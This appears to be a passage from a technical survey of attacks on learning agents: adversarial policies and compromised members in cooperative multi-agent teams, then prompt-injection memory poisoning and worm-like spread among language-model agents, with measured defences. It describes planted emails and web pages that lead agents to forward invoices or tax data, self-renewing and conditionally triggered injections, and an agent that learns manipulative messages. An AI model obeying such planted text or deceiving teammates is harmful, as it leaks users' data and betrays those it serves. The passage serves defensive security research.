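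Harm can also come from a participant who does very little. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a simulated human learned to make a robot freeze for the rest of the episode by loitering near a corner. The robots had trained only alongside humans who moved at random, so the result is more informative about the effects of narrow training than about how well-prepared robots would behave.

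### When the victim can change

*SUB-PLAY* notes that most research on adversarial policies assumes that there are only two players, that the attacker observes everything, and that the victim's policy never changes. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) points out that, under the last assumption, an attacker who controls a member of the victim's own team also faces an MDP.

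Gleave and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. An attacker with a private copy of a frozen model can practise on it and reuse whatever works. Practice is harder without a copy, because an attacker who could meet a bank's trading program only on a live market would lose money on every failed attempt, and millions of attempts would leave a record.

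A victim that adapts can exploit the attacker's specialisation. If the rock-paper-scissors victim notices that its opponent always plays paper, it can switch to scissors and win every game. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the victim while an attacker is still looking for a weakness. The attacker then has to adapt too, and may try to poison the updates.

Retraining a victim against one attacker can leave it unprepared for a stronger one. In StarCraft II, Guo and colleagues retrained a victim against an attacker that maximised its own reward. The victim then avoided defeat in 87 per cent of games against that attacker, but in only 4 per cent against a stronger attacker that maximised the difference between its own reward and the victim's. A second victim, retrained against the stronger attacker, avoided defeat in 89 per cent of games against it and 99 per cent against the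 weaker one. Guo and colleagues tested both victims only against existing attackers.

*GPT-Red* (2026) describes training some language models to write prompt injections and others to resist them. Attackers trained alone worked mainly against the defender they had practised on. When both sides trained together, the attackers found a strategy, the defenders learned to resist it, and the attackers moved on to another. The defenders' resistance to attacks not used in training rose almost steadily. The nine-round version of KataGo also beat nearly all the attackers from earlier rounds, but its weakness appeared only when someone trained a new attacker against the finished program.

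## Compromised members and messages in cooperating teams

Robots that learn to work as a team train with partners that share their reward, unlike a Go program, which trains against opponents that try to beat it. Their training therefore does not prepare them for a harmful partner. An attacker can exploit this by taking over one robot or altering what it observes or sends.

The attack budget then includes a number of agents, m out of n, and this limit can mean two things. If Cₜ is the set of agents under the attacker's control at step t, a threat model may require

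|Cₜ| ≤ m at every step, or |C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ C_T| ≤ m over the whole episode

With m = 1, the attacker in the first version can control a different robot at every step, and so can control each member of a ten-robot team over ten steps. In the second version, the attacker must control the same robot throughout.

An attacker targeting a cooperating team has to choose which members to compromise, as well as when to strike and what to change. In a team of ten robots, an attacker who can control two has 45 pairs to choose from. The choice matters because perhaps only one pair is about to meet at a crossing, and a random choice finds that pair one time in 45. If the pair stays fixed, the attacker can try all 45 in a simulator and keep the best. If it can change at every step, there are 2,025 possible schedules for two steps and more than 184 million for five.

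### How harm reaches the other members

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of simulated battles as a common benchmark, and many experiments on this problem use it. A separate agent controls each soldier and acts only on what that soldier can observe.

A compromised soldier can harm its teammates through the state they share. If it walks away, they face the same enemies with fewer fighters, however well they play. It can also exploit what they have learned to expect. In one battle that Li and colleagues describe, a compromised soldier moved forward, and two injured teammates retreated as if help were coming. This left a weaker soldier exposed, and the enemy killed it immediately. In teams that communicate, false messages can cause similar mistakes without any suspicious movement.

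### Attacks through a single member

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a team of five through one soldier chosen in advance. The attacker first learned by trial and error which of that soldier's actions would hurt the team most. It then used the gradients of the soldier's network to alter what the soldier observed so that it took those actions. Each observation consisted of 96 numbers between −1 and 1, and the changes to them added up to 8.3 on average. The team's win rate fell from about 99 per cent to zero. Its average reward fell from 20 to 9.4, almost exactly as low as when the attacker controlled the soldier directly.

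The soldier usually hid until its team was nearly beaten, then walked towards the enemy and died. But when it acted at random instead, the team still won only 3.4 per cent of games. Choosing its actions carefully therefore added little to the damage done by losing one useful fighter out of five.

An attacker may also be able to make the other members act badly. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker that controls one member but can't choose which. The attacker has no access to the victims' parameters, rewards or observations. It sees the full state of the environment while training in a simulator, but only its own observations during the attack.

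The attacker trains a network to predict each teammate's next action, while a second learning agent proposes actions for the teammates that would hurt the team. The attacker's reward is

r′ = r + λI

where r measures damage to the team, I measures how far the attacker's behaviour moves the teammates towards the proposed actions, and λ sets the weight of I. A more obvious choice for I would be mutual information between the attacker's actions and its teammates' actions. But an attacker could raise that by following its teammates around, which would make their actions easy to predict from its own without changing them. Li and colleagues therefore removed the part of the measure that rewards such imitation.

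Their attack did more damage than four other attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. In a battle of ten soldiers against eleven, it split the team into groups that arrived at different times and fired at different enemies. Andam and colleagues' Misalign attack also aims to divide a team's fire, but by altering the agents' observations.

Li and colleagues also tested their attack on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. Under the other attacks, the compromised robot moved away and the other nine gathered as usual. Under Li and colleagues' attack, one of the nine joined the compromised robot instead of the group. The influence therefore carries over from simulation to real robots, although the other eight still gathered correctly.

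### Attacking the agents that come to help

A team can often compensate for one failing member. The *Wolfpack* attack, which chooses its moment by forecasting the loss over several steps, also targets the teammates that would compensate:

1. Pick one agent at random and replace its action with the one that most lowers the team's estimated value.
2. Estimate which teammates would change their behaviour most in response.
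3. For the next few steps, replace those teammates' actions with harmful ones.

The attacker needs the team's value estimates and the power to override actions. The table shows average win rates over six StarCraft battles. The single-target attack combines several attackers, each of which overrides one agent at a time:

| Team's training | No attack | Single-target attack | Wolfpack attack |
|---|---|---|---|
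| Ordinary | 98.7% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Against single-target attacks | 97.0% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Against Wolfpack attacks | 99.4% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

In a battle with eight soldiers a side, a Wolfpack attack lasting four steps cut the ordinary team's win rate from 97.6 to 11.4 per cent. It could override ten actions, one at the first step and three at each of the next three. A single-target attack over the same four steps could override only four, so the table compares attacks with unequal budgets. In another test, attacking the soldiers closest to the first victim instead of the helpers did less damage, which is better evidence for choosing the helpers. Wolfpack did less damage than the single-target attack in a battle with three soldiers a side, where the ordinary team won 84.4 per cent of games against Wolfpack and 72.4 per cent against the single-target attack.

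Stronger versions of the Wolfpack attack may exist. The attacker relies on value estimates, and Lin and colleagues warn that a team's estimates of this kind become inaccurate when a member misbehaves, because the team learned them assuming that everyone would choose the best action.

### Choosing a new victim at every step

Chen and colleagues let the attacker choose the victim and the harmful action at each step. Choosing among all combinations at once made learning difficult, so one network picks the victim and another then picks its action. The attacker uses surrogate models of the victims to find a slightly falsified observation that should produce the chosen action.

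The table compares attacks at every step on two battles. The detection score, known as F1, combines missed attacks and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1:

| Attack | Win rate, 8 soldiers | Win rate, 27 soldiers | Detection score, 8 soldiers | Detection score, 27 soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94% | – | – |
| New victim at each step (Chen and colleagues) | 0% | 28% | 0.59 | 0.36 |
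| Observations of every soldier, random changes | 6% | 23% | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Actions of one fixed soldier (Li and colleagues) | 25% | 39% | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Observations of one fixed soldier (Lin and colleagues) | 32% | 47% | 0.69 | 0.62 |

In the larger battle, the attack on changing victims did nearly as much damage as random changes to all 27 soldiers, even though the random changes were about twice as large. It was also harder to detect. The detector predicts each agent's actions and looks for unlikely ones, and an attacker who keeps switching victims may leave too little evidence of an attack on any one agent.

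But the attacks on fixed victims have a different budget from the attack by Chen and colleagues, which alters one agent per step and could affect the whole team over an episode. A defender who found and isolated one compromised soldier would stop the attacks in the last two rows, but not the one that changes victims.

### The network and the sender

An attacker can alter a message between two members or make a member send a false one. The first kind of attack fits a model from classical computer security that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in the early 1980s, in which the attacker can read, block, alter and send any message on a network but can't break the encryption. If members sign their messages with secret keys, such an attacker can still delay or block messages, but the receivers will reject altered ones.

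Signatures don't protect against false messages from a compromised robot, because the robot has a valid key and a signature verifies only who sent a message. Teammates are also likely to act on these messages, because following their partners' messages was useful during training.

The two attackers control different shares of the messages. In a team of ten where everyone sends messages to everyone else, a lying robot controls one of the nine messages that each teammate receives, and the teammate may be able to outvote it by comparing all nine. An attacker on the network next to one robot may control all nine messages that this robot receives, so comparing them won't help. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023) limits the attacker differently. The attacker alters each message with probability p, and the receivers don't know which ones were altered.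 If p is 0.2 and the alterations are independent, most of a robot's nine messages are false only about 2 per cent of the time. A defence that works under this limit could fail completely against the attacker next to the robot.

Standen and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who knows the agents' networks and intercepts messages to one agent at a time. The attacker measures how strongly a small change to each message would push the receiver towards a harmful action. It targets the agent whose most influential messages have the greatest total influence, and alters those messages when the total exceeds a threshold.

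The clearest results come from a traffic game with up to 20 cars and four junctions. When cars shared their full observations and the attacker intervened at about half the steps, collisions rose from 0.14 per episode to 18. Another attacker, which chose the car and the moment differently, changed the victim's action every time but caused only 0.16 collisions per episode. The cars can only stop or go, so both attackers forced the same kind of error, and the difference came from which car made it and when. Choosing which messages to alter mattered much less here, since altering random messages did about as much damage when the method of choosing the car and the moment stayed the same.

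Cars that had learned their own short code were far harder to attack, with at most 0.67 collisions per episode. The limited attack budget may explain this more than the learned code does. Each message was a pair of numbers such as (1, 1) or (1, −1), and the attacker could move it by at most 1, half the distance between those two messages. An attacker who could replace one valid message with another might do much more damage.

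### Members that send false messages

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, studied vehicles that share processed sensor data to detect objects around them. A compromised vehicle adds a small change to its own message, and the attacker knows the network that the receivers use. The table gives the victim's average precision, a measure of detection accuracy out of 100. The number of vehicles includes the attackers:

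| Vehicles | No attack | One attacker | Two, coordinated | Three, coordinated | Three, uncoordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | – | – | – |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 28.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 54.5 | 35.1 | 51.6 |

Honest vehicles reduce the effect of a false message, but the share of attackers alone doesn't determine the damage. When half of the vehicles are attackers, precision is 7.6 with two vehicles, 28.3 with four and 35.1 with six. A threat model therefore has to specify the number of attackers, the total number of vehicles, and whether the attackers work together.

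Random noise of the same size had no effect. An attacker who didn't know the network but could eavesdrop on messages trained a surrogate to produce similar messages. With two vehicles, this attack reduced precision only to 72.5.

A receiver that combines messages using medians instead of averages is less affected by one extreme message. With six vehicles and one attacker, using medians raised precision from 76.2 to 86.3, but it lowered precision from 92.9 to 90.8 when there was no attack. Training against the attack worked better when the number of attackers in training matched the number in testing. A group of four trained against one attacker scored 90.0 against one but 75.3 against three, while a group trained against three scored 88.5 against three.

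Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, consider a team member that chooses its actions normally and only alters its messages, which makes it harder to identify. The attacker learns to alter messages in ways that lower the team's return, and is penalized for large changes. A filter estimates whether each message is malicious and, if so, tries to reconstruct the original. An attacker who knows about the filter can learn to get past it, so Xue and colleagues train filters and attackers against each other. They also assume that malicious members don't cooperate, because cooperating might expose them. This assumption may exclude the more damaging attack, since Tu and colleagues found that when three of six vehicles were attackers, coordination between them lowered precision from 51.6 to 35.1.

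A member may also lie because doing so increases its own reward, even if no outsider has compromised it. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained one self-interested agent among cooperative ones on tasks such as path planning. The self-interested agent learned to send manipulative messages and did significantly better than the cooperative team.

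### Hidden types and changing beliefs

Engineers call a fault Byzantine if the faulty part can behave in any way, including lying, and the other parts don't know which one is faulty. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li and colleagues give each agent i a hidden type θᵢ, which is 0 if the agent cooperates and 1 if an attacker chooses its actions. The types stay fixed throughout the episode. Each agent starts with a prior probability for every combination of types and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes the others.

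Suppose a robot initially gives a teammate a 10 per cent chance of being compromised. At each step, an honest teammate would leave its post with probability 0.05 and a compromised one with probability 0.6. If the teammate leaves once, the robot's belief that it is compromised rises to

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 57 per cent

If it leaves again at the next step, the belief rises to 94 per cent.

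The robot then has to decide whether to cooperate. Suppose lifting a load together is worth 10 with an honest partner and −20 with a compromised one, while working alone is worth 4. Cooperating is better if the chance that the partner is compromised is below 20 per cent. A robot that relies only on its 10 per cent prior always cooperates and averages 7. One that could identify a compromised partner in advance would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4.

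Li and colleagues therefore look for team policies that

maximise E[ min over π̂ of V_θ(s) ], averaged over p(θ | H)

Here π̂ is the attacker's policy, V_θ(s) is the team's value when the types are θ, and p(θ | H) is an agent's belief after the history H. The result is an *ex interim* equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can against the worst attacker, given its current belief. An *ex ante* equilibrium uses only the prior. The paper proves that, as time goes to infinity, the policy based on beliefs does at least as well under the worst attack as the one based on the prior. This guarantee may not help much in a short battle, where the attacker can do most of the damage before the others have enough evidence.

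Exact updating requires knowing how the other agents choose their actions, so in practice a neural network learns to estimate the types from an agent's history. The tests used a simple matrix game, a food-collection task and a StarCraft battle of four soldiers against three. Against an attacker trained to do as much harm as possible, the method performed about as well as agents told which teammates were compromised. Averaged over several kinds of attack and malfunction, its reward was 5.81, 5.88 and 25.45 per cent higher than that of earlier methods in the three environments. It also worked against false observations, which were not part of its training.

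The experiments allow only one compromised agent per episode. Li and colleagues describe several attackers and occasional interference as straightforward extensions. But in a team of ten, allowing up to two compromised members instead of one increases the number of possible combinations of compromised members, including none, from 11 to 56. If the attacker can also change victims, as Chen and colleagues assume, an agent's past good behaviour is no longer reliable evidence that it is honest now.

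### When agents trust too little

In the lifting example, a robot that treated every teammate as compromised would always work alone and earn 4, even though nine in ten partners are honest. Li and colleagues criticise earlier methods for such caution, because an attacker is unlikely to control everyone. In their StarCraft battle, a team that relied only on its prior beliefs split its fire between two enemies, while the team that updated its beliefs concentrated it.

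Training against too strong an attacker can also prevent a team from learning to cooperate. In the battle with eight soldiers a side, *Wolfpack* reports the best defence when the training attacks targeted three helpers, and worse learning when they targeted four. But robust training need not make a team worse under normal conditions. The team trained against Wolfpack attacks won slightly more unattacked games than the ordinary team, while one trained with an older method won only 92.5 per cent. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) also found that robust training sometimes improved normal performance, although that training prepared teams for changed conditions such as noisy observations, not for attackers.

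Basing suspicion on behaviour creates a different risk, because honest agents sometimes behave oddly. In the lifting example, an honest teammate that leaves its post once also raises the robot's suspicion to 57 per cent. If the teammate then stays at its post, suspicion falls to 36 per cent after one step and 19 per cent after two, so the robot works alone twice before it cooperates again. An attacker who could make an honest robot leave its post with a single false observation would prevent cooperation for both of those steps. The attacker could keep the team from working together by doing this to different robots in turn, without taking control of any of them.

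## Planted instructions that persist in a language-model agent's memory

A language-model agent with persistent memory writes records in one session and reads them in later ones. A session is one conversation or task, after which the model's input starts again empty. An ordinary prompt injection stops working when the session ends. But if the agent saves the attacker's text, or a summary of it, a single exposure can change what the agent does months later, on tasks the attacker never saw.

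*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misrepresents a user's wishes and asks the agent to forward invoices to an outside address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may record the request as the user's preference and forward every later invoice too.

The saved text can act like a backdoor without anyone tampering with the model's training. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) point out in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* that external memory is reversible and auditable. The owner can therefore delete a planted entry, but has to find it first.

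### The access an attacker needs

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) lists three preconditions for stealing data this way: the agent must have persistent memory, a tool that reads untrusted content and a tool that sends data out. Many email assistants have all three. The attacker sends an email and has no access to the memory store, the user's requests or the agent's software, but knows which tools and memory system the agent uses and can therefore practise on a copy.

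Other attacks assume that the attacker can write to the store directly. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes one, AgentPoison, which succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time with fewer than 0.1 per cent of the entries poisoned. The attacker chooses the exact wording of each poisoned entry and doesn't need the agent to save it. Restricting access to the store would stop AgentPoison but not the email, because the agent has permission to write to the store and saves that entry itself.

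### From reading to action

Planted text has to get through several stages before it affects a later task:

| Stage | How the text can be lost | How it can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The agent saves only what the user wrote | The agent saves the whole session, including what it read |
| Summarising | The summary leaves it out | The summary restates it as a fact or rule, without its source |
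| Storing | Newer records push it out | Newer records repeat it |
| Retrieval | The later task doesn't resemble it | The agent loads it every time, or finds it through a related record |
| Action | The model ignores it | The model treats it as established practice |

Summarising can make a false claim sound more certain. Lin, Hao and colleagues describe a study in which an agent sometimes recorded a user's claim with more confidence than the user had expressed.

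*MemoryDojo* measures several of these stages separately. It consists of 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, each 3 to 60 sessions long, and supports five memory systems. The team added planted text once, to the result of one tool call, and then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna on sequences within a single domain, with the text planted in the first session:

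| Memory system | What it stores | Text saved, at least in part | Retrieved in later tasks | Followed when retrieved | Followed in later tasks | Followed in later tasks, tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and relations | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | Core notes, conversations and an archive | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
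| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full sessions | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

The share of later tasks in which the agent follows the planted text is the retrieval rate times the rate at which it follows retrieved text. For A-MEM, that is 0.898 × 0.234, or 21 per cent. Mem0 loses much of the text at the writing stage, when a language model picks out the facts worth keeping. Graphiti loses it at retrieval. In one banking run, it stored the planted text word for word, but its search returned only short facts about relations, which didn't include the text. In Memora, a search that matches a harmless fact may also return the full session that contains the attack.

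For the last column, a language model rewrote the text over several rounds, using a description of the memory system and trial runs in a separate simulation. With Letta, the rewriting hardly changed how often the agent retrieved the text, but when the agent did retrieve it, it followed the text 64.1 per cent of the time, up from 23.6 per cent.

An agent that has been in use for months may be harder to poison than these figures suggest. The team also loaded about 48 harmless conversations into memory before sequences that mixed all four domains. Without those conversations, the agent followed the planted text in 3 to 14 per cent of later tasks. With them, the rate fell to between 0 and 5 per cent, and Letta went from the highest rate to zero. Low rates per task can still add up over a run. With Memora, the agent followed the text at least once in 45 per cent of runs.

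### How exposure adds up

If each write has probability p of saving a planted entry, and the writes are independent, the chance of at least one such entry in N writes is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.01 and N = 300, this is about 95 per cent. In *MemoryDojo*, four of the five systems almost always saved at least part of the planted text once the agent had read it. For an agent with one of those four systems, p is therefore roughly the share of sessions in which the agent reads hostile content.

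In practice, writes to memory are seldom independent. Suppose the 300 records come from only ten websites, and each site has a 1 per cent chance of being hostile and poisoning every record made from it. The chance of at least one poisoned record is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. But an attacker who learns what the agent saves can improve the planted text and raise p.

The formula also assumes that the agent never deletes anything. If the memory keeps only the last 50 records, the chance that it contains a poisoned one at any moment is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. The chance that it contained one at some point is still 95 per cent, and that record may have caused harm before the agent deleted it.

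A saved entry also does not always cause harm. If the agent retrieves and follows only one planted entry in ten, p falls to 0.001 and the chance of harm falls to 26 per cent.

### Text that renews itself

Some planted text is designed to resist deletion. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) attack the step where an agent updates its memory, using only web pages that the agent reads. They tested web-browsing agents running on Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, first on tasks that led to a hostile page and then on 20 unrelated tasks.

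One type of agent dropped the oldest text from its history when it ran out of room, so ordinary injections soon disappeared. The new attack made the agent keep returning to the hostile page, which added a fresh copy of the injection to the history before the old one dropped out. The injection was still in the history at every step of the test.

The other type searched a database of 3,000 records for those closest in meaning to the current task. Here the attacker surrounded the instruction with sentences on many common topics so that it would match unrelated requests. After 300 visits to hostile content, the database contained about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the agent retrieved 50 records, about 23 contained the attack, whereas a random selection would have included about four.

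The attack's success rate depended heavily on the form of the memory. Agents that stored their raw history followed the attacker's commands in about 77 per cent of later tasks, compared with about 12 per cent for agents that stored written reflections and between 3 and 15 per cent for those that stored refined lessons. The assumption of 300 visits also favours the attacker, because the experimenters chose tasks that would take the agent to the hostile page.

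### Text that waits

An attacker can also write a condition into planted text, so that the attack tempo depends on what the user later says or does.

In the Trojan Hippo attack, the condition is a sensitive topic, such as tax or health. The agent reads one malicious email and saves its instruction. When the user later mentions their income in a question about tax, the agent emails the question to the attacker. Das and colleagues tested this on a simulated email assistant, with 100 harmless sessions between the email and the sensitive question. An attack counted as successful only if all the personal data in the user's message reached the attacker:

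| Memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of saved facts | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Search over past conversations | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Recent history kept in the input | 100% | 60% | 35% |

An automated search designed the emails for the first two models, but the team tested GPT-5 with the emails designed for GPT-5-mini, so the low figures for GPT-5 are weak evidence that it is safer. Results also depended heavily on the order of the harmless sessions. When the team shuffled them in 20 further trials, the standard deviation for search over past conversations was 43 percentage points.

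Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, compare conditional text with two other kinds of planted record. The payment agent could encounter all three:

- Single-record corruption. One record gives a false account number for a supplier.
- Combined corruption. One record notes that the supplier has two accounts, another that payments to the newer account clear faster, and a third gives its number. Each seems harmless alone.
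- Context-triggered corruption. A record asks for a copy of the month-end report to go to an outside address, and has no effect until the agent prepares that report.

The benchmark contains 1,227 cases, which the team ran on ten models and three forms of memory. Without a defence, single records corrupted the agent's answer in 45 per cent of tests, combined records in 52 per cent and context-triggered records in 77 per cent. A combined attack works only if the agent retrieves every piece. If it retrieves each of three pieces independently with probability 0.8, it has all three only 51 per cent of the time.

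These rates may be too high, because a program scored the answers by matching words. In a check, human readers agreed with the program that 193 answers were corrupted, but the program also marked 63 answers as corrupted that the readers found ambiguous.

### Why the success rates differ

The four studies give the attacker different opportunities and count success differently:

| Study | What the agent reads | Exposures | Later test | Attack success without a defence |
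|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zombie Agents* | Hostile web pages | 3 or 300 | 20 unrelated tasks | About 77% with raw history |
| *Trojan Hippo Bench* | An email | 1 | One session on the chosen topic | 80–100% with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| *MemPoison* | Messages from a user, a tool or another agent | 1 or more | A task designed to call up the record | 63% on average |
| *MemoryDojo* | Text added to one tool result | 1 | Every later task in the sequence | 8–21%, or 9–46% with tuned text |

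*Trojan Hippo Bench* reports an 80 per cent success rate against Mem0 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while *MemoryDojo* reports 21 per cent for tuned text on GPT-5.6-Luna. The rates differ partly because the first covers one session whose topic matches the planted condition, while the second covers every later task, including those where the text is irrelevant. Counting runs in which the agent followed the text at least once raises the second figure to 40 per cent. A matching topic probably also helps retrieval, since a question about tax resembles a stored instruction about tax.

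In their undefended tests, Gao and colleagues save every planted record themselves, whereas the other attackers have to get theirs saved. Their figure of 63 per cent therefore excludes failures at the writing stage. Leaving out failures at one stage can greatly raise the reported success rate. Lin, Hao and colleagues report that another attack, InjecMEM, succeeds 76.6 per cent of the time when the agent retrieves the planted record, but only 35.6 per cent of the time when failed retrievals are counted too.

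### Defences and what they cost

In *Zombie Agents*, three versions of a warning in the prompt lowered the attack's success rate by only about 10 to 15 percentage points, leaving it above 60 per cent. One version put marks around untrusted text and told the model never to obey anything between them. But it marked only the current web page, not the retrieved memory, so the test provides little evidence about how well marking both would work.

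Filters at the writing stage have to judge a record before anyone knows how the agent will use it. Gao and colleagues compared several with a method that uses provenance labels, which record where each entry came from, to rank less trusted sources lower at retrieval:

| Defence | Single record | Combined | Context-triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Rank less trusted sources lower | 44% | 17% | 72% |
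| Reject records that conflict with older ones | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Let a language model judge each record | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Source ranking, conflict check and novelty check together | 4% | 12% | 14% |

Ranking sources helps most against attacks that combine several records, because these fail if even one record is lost. The conflict check works best on single records that directly contradict information the agent already has.

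Accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed within about a percentage point of its original 94 per cent, but this score doesn't measure how often the conflict and novelty checks would reject a genuine change, because they let the original, genuine information into memory without inspection. A supplier's real notice of a new bank account, for example, looks much like a false one. As a control, the team rejected every new record. Corruption fell to 3.7 per cent, but the agent completed only 2.2 per cent of the tasks that depended on a genuine update.

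Changing how an agent searches its memory can reduce harm without lowering accuracy on ordinary tasks. In a test of GPT-5 using Mem0 with 500 other records, searching by meaning alone instead of by both meaning and keywords cut context-triggered corruption from 50 to 32 per cent and slightly improved ordinary-task accuracy.

Das and colleagues measured usefulness on seven kinds of task, which shows more clearly what each defence breaks. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with search over past conversations:

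| Defence | Attack success | Average task success | What suffers most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | – |
| Save only the user's messages | 5% | 89% | Recalling the agent's own suggestions |
| Save nothing after reading email | 5% | 71% | Recalling anything from those sessions |
| Limit records to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | No single kind of task |
| Label untrusted data and block sending | 0% | 71% | Replying after reading the inbox |

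The remaining 5 per cent may come from the agent reading the malicious email again during the later session, since an agent with no memory also leaked data in 5 per cent of runs. The length limit is the least reliable of these defences. The limit left attack success at 85 per cent for an agent that kept a list of saved facts, because the attacker could write shorter text.

The defence in the last row combines provenance labels with a check on tool calls. It follows four rules:

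1. A session becomes untrusted when the agent reads outside content or retrieves an untrusted record.
2. It stays untrusted until it ends.
3. Each new record takes the session's status at the time of writing.
4. In an untrusted session, the software blocks every tool that sends data out.

The agent has to read the malicious email before it can save the instruction, so the saved record is untrusted. Retrieving that record makes the later session untrusted too, so the software blocks the agent's email to the attacker. The proof doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

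It depends on complete labels and a correct list of sending tools. A tool that fetches web pages can also send data, because the agent can put the data in the address it requests, as in *Zombie Agents*. The rules also don't stop attacks that cause harm without sending data, such as one in *MemoryDojo* that makes the agent recommend a particular hotel.

An attack is also hard to remove once discovered. When an agent follows a planted instruction and records what it did, it creates another copy of the instruction. With A-MEM and tuned text, 63 per cent of the retrievals that contained the attack included a copy written after the original, so deleting only the original would still have left the attack in many retrievals.

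A system can delete such copies if it records which sources each summary draws on, but it may also delete much genuine information. Lin, Hao and colleagues describe a test of one such system, LinEra, on ten long conversations. When each summary covered a whole session, deleting 1 per cent of the conversation turns erased 73 per cent of the summaries, and the agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100. When each summary covered only four turns, the same deletion erased 3.8 per cent of the summaries, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7.

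## Attacks that spread from one language-model agent to another

An agent that follows a planted instruction may copy it into its own memory, or into an email, shared file or message that another agent reads. If the second agent also follows the instruction and passes it on, the attack spreads with no further effort from the attacker.

For example, a supplier might hide an instruction in an invoice. The payment agent repeats it in a summary for the agent that approves large payments, and that agent repeats it in a monthly report that the auditors' agent reads. The supplier has no access to the approving agent or to the auditors' systems.

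### A simple model of spread

Epidemiologists have a standard equation for infections that people can catch again after recovering. Let I be the share of agents that carry the attack and β the rate at which an infected agent would infect others if all its contacts were clean. Let γ be the rate at which infected agents become clean again, for example because the text drops out of their memory. Only a share 1 − I of contacts are clean, so

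dI/dt = βI(1 − I) − γI

When I is close to zero, the right-hand side is roughly (β − γ)I. The infected share therefore grows if β is greater than γ, and otherwise shrinks. Growth stops when new infections balance recoveries, β(1 − I) = γ, which gives a steady share of

I* = 1 − γ/β

With γ = 0.2, the model gives these results:

| β | Steady infected share | Early doubling time | Chance that an attack on one agent dies out |
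|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2/3 | 1.7 time units | 1/3 |
| 0.3 | 1/3 | 6.9 time units | 2/3 |
| 0.2 or less | 0 | – | Certain |

The last column comes from a version of the model with random infections and recoveries in a very large population. Halving β from 0.6 to 0.3 halves the final share and makes early growth four times slower, which gives people more time to notice. To stop the spread when β is 0.6, a defence has to block two thirds of transmissions or make two thirds of agents immune.

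Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used a similar equation in *Agent Smith*, an early study of this kind of attack:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I)/2 − γI

In the simulation, agents chat in random pairs, and only the agent that asks the questions can infect its partner, so the first term is halved. The attack then spreads only if β is greater than 2γ, and the steady share of infected agents is 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.2, one third of agents end up infected instead of two thirds, and with β = 0.3 the attack dies out. An estimate of β from one model therefore can't be used unchanged in another.

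The attacker in *Agent Smith* places an altered image in one agent's memory. The agent retrieves the image during a chat and shows it to its partner, which stores it. In simulations with up to a million agents, the image reached almost all of them in about 30 rounds. The software stored and forwarded exact copies of the image, so the attack did not need to make any agent reproduce it.

Text can also carry an attack from one agent to another. As *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes, Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) showed instructions passing directly between connected language models, and Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2025) built a worm that spreads through email assistants that automatically index incoming mail and retrieve it when writing replies.

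### Ideas that agents agree to pass on

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that spread through persuasion. In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project. The researchers infected one agent by planting an idea in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads first, and allowed that agent only to send messages. Each agent had 30 turns. A language model then read the agents' memory files and counted an agent as infected only if its file clearly advocated the planted idea.

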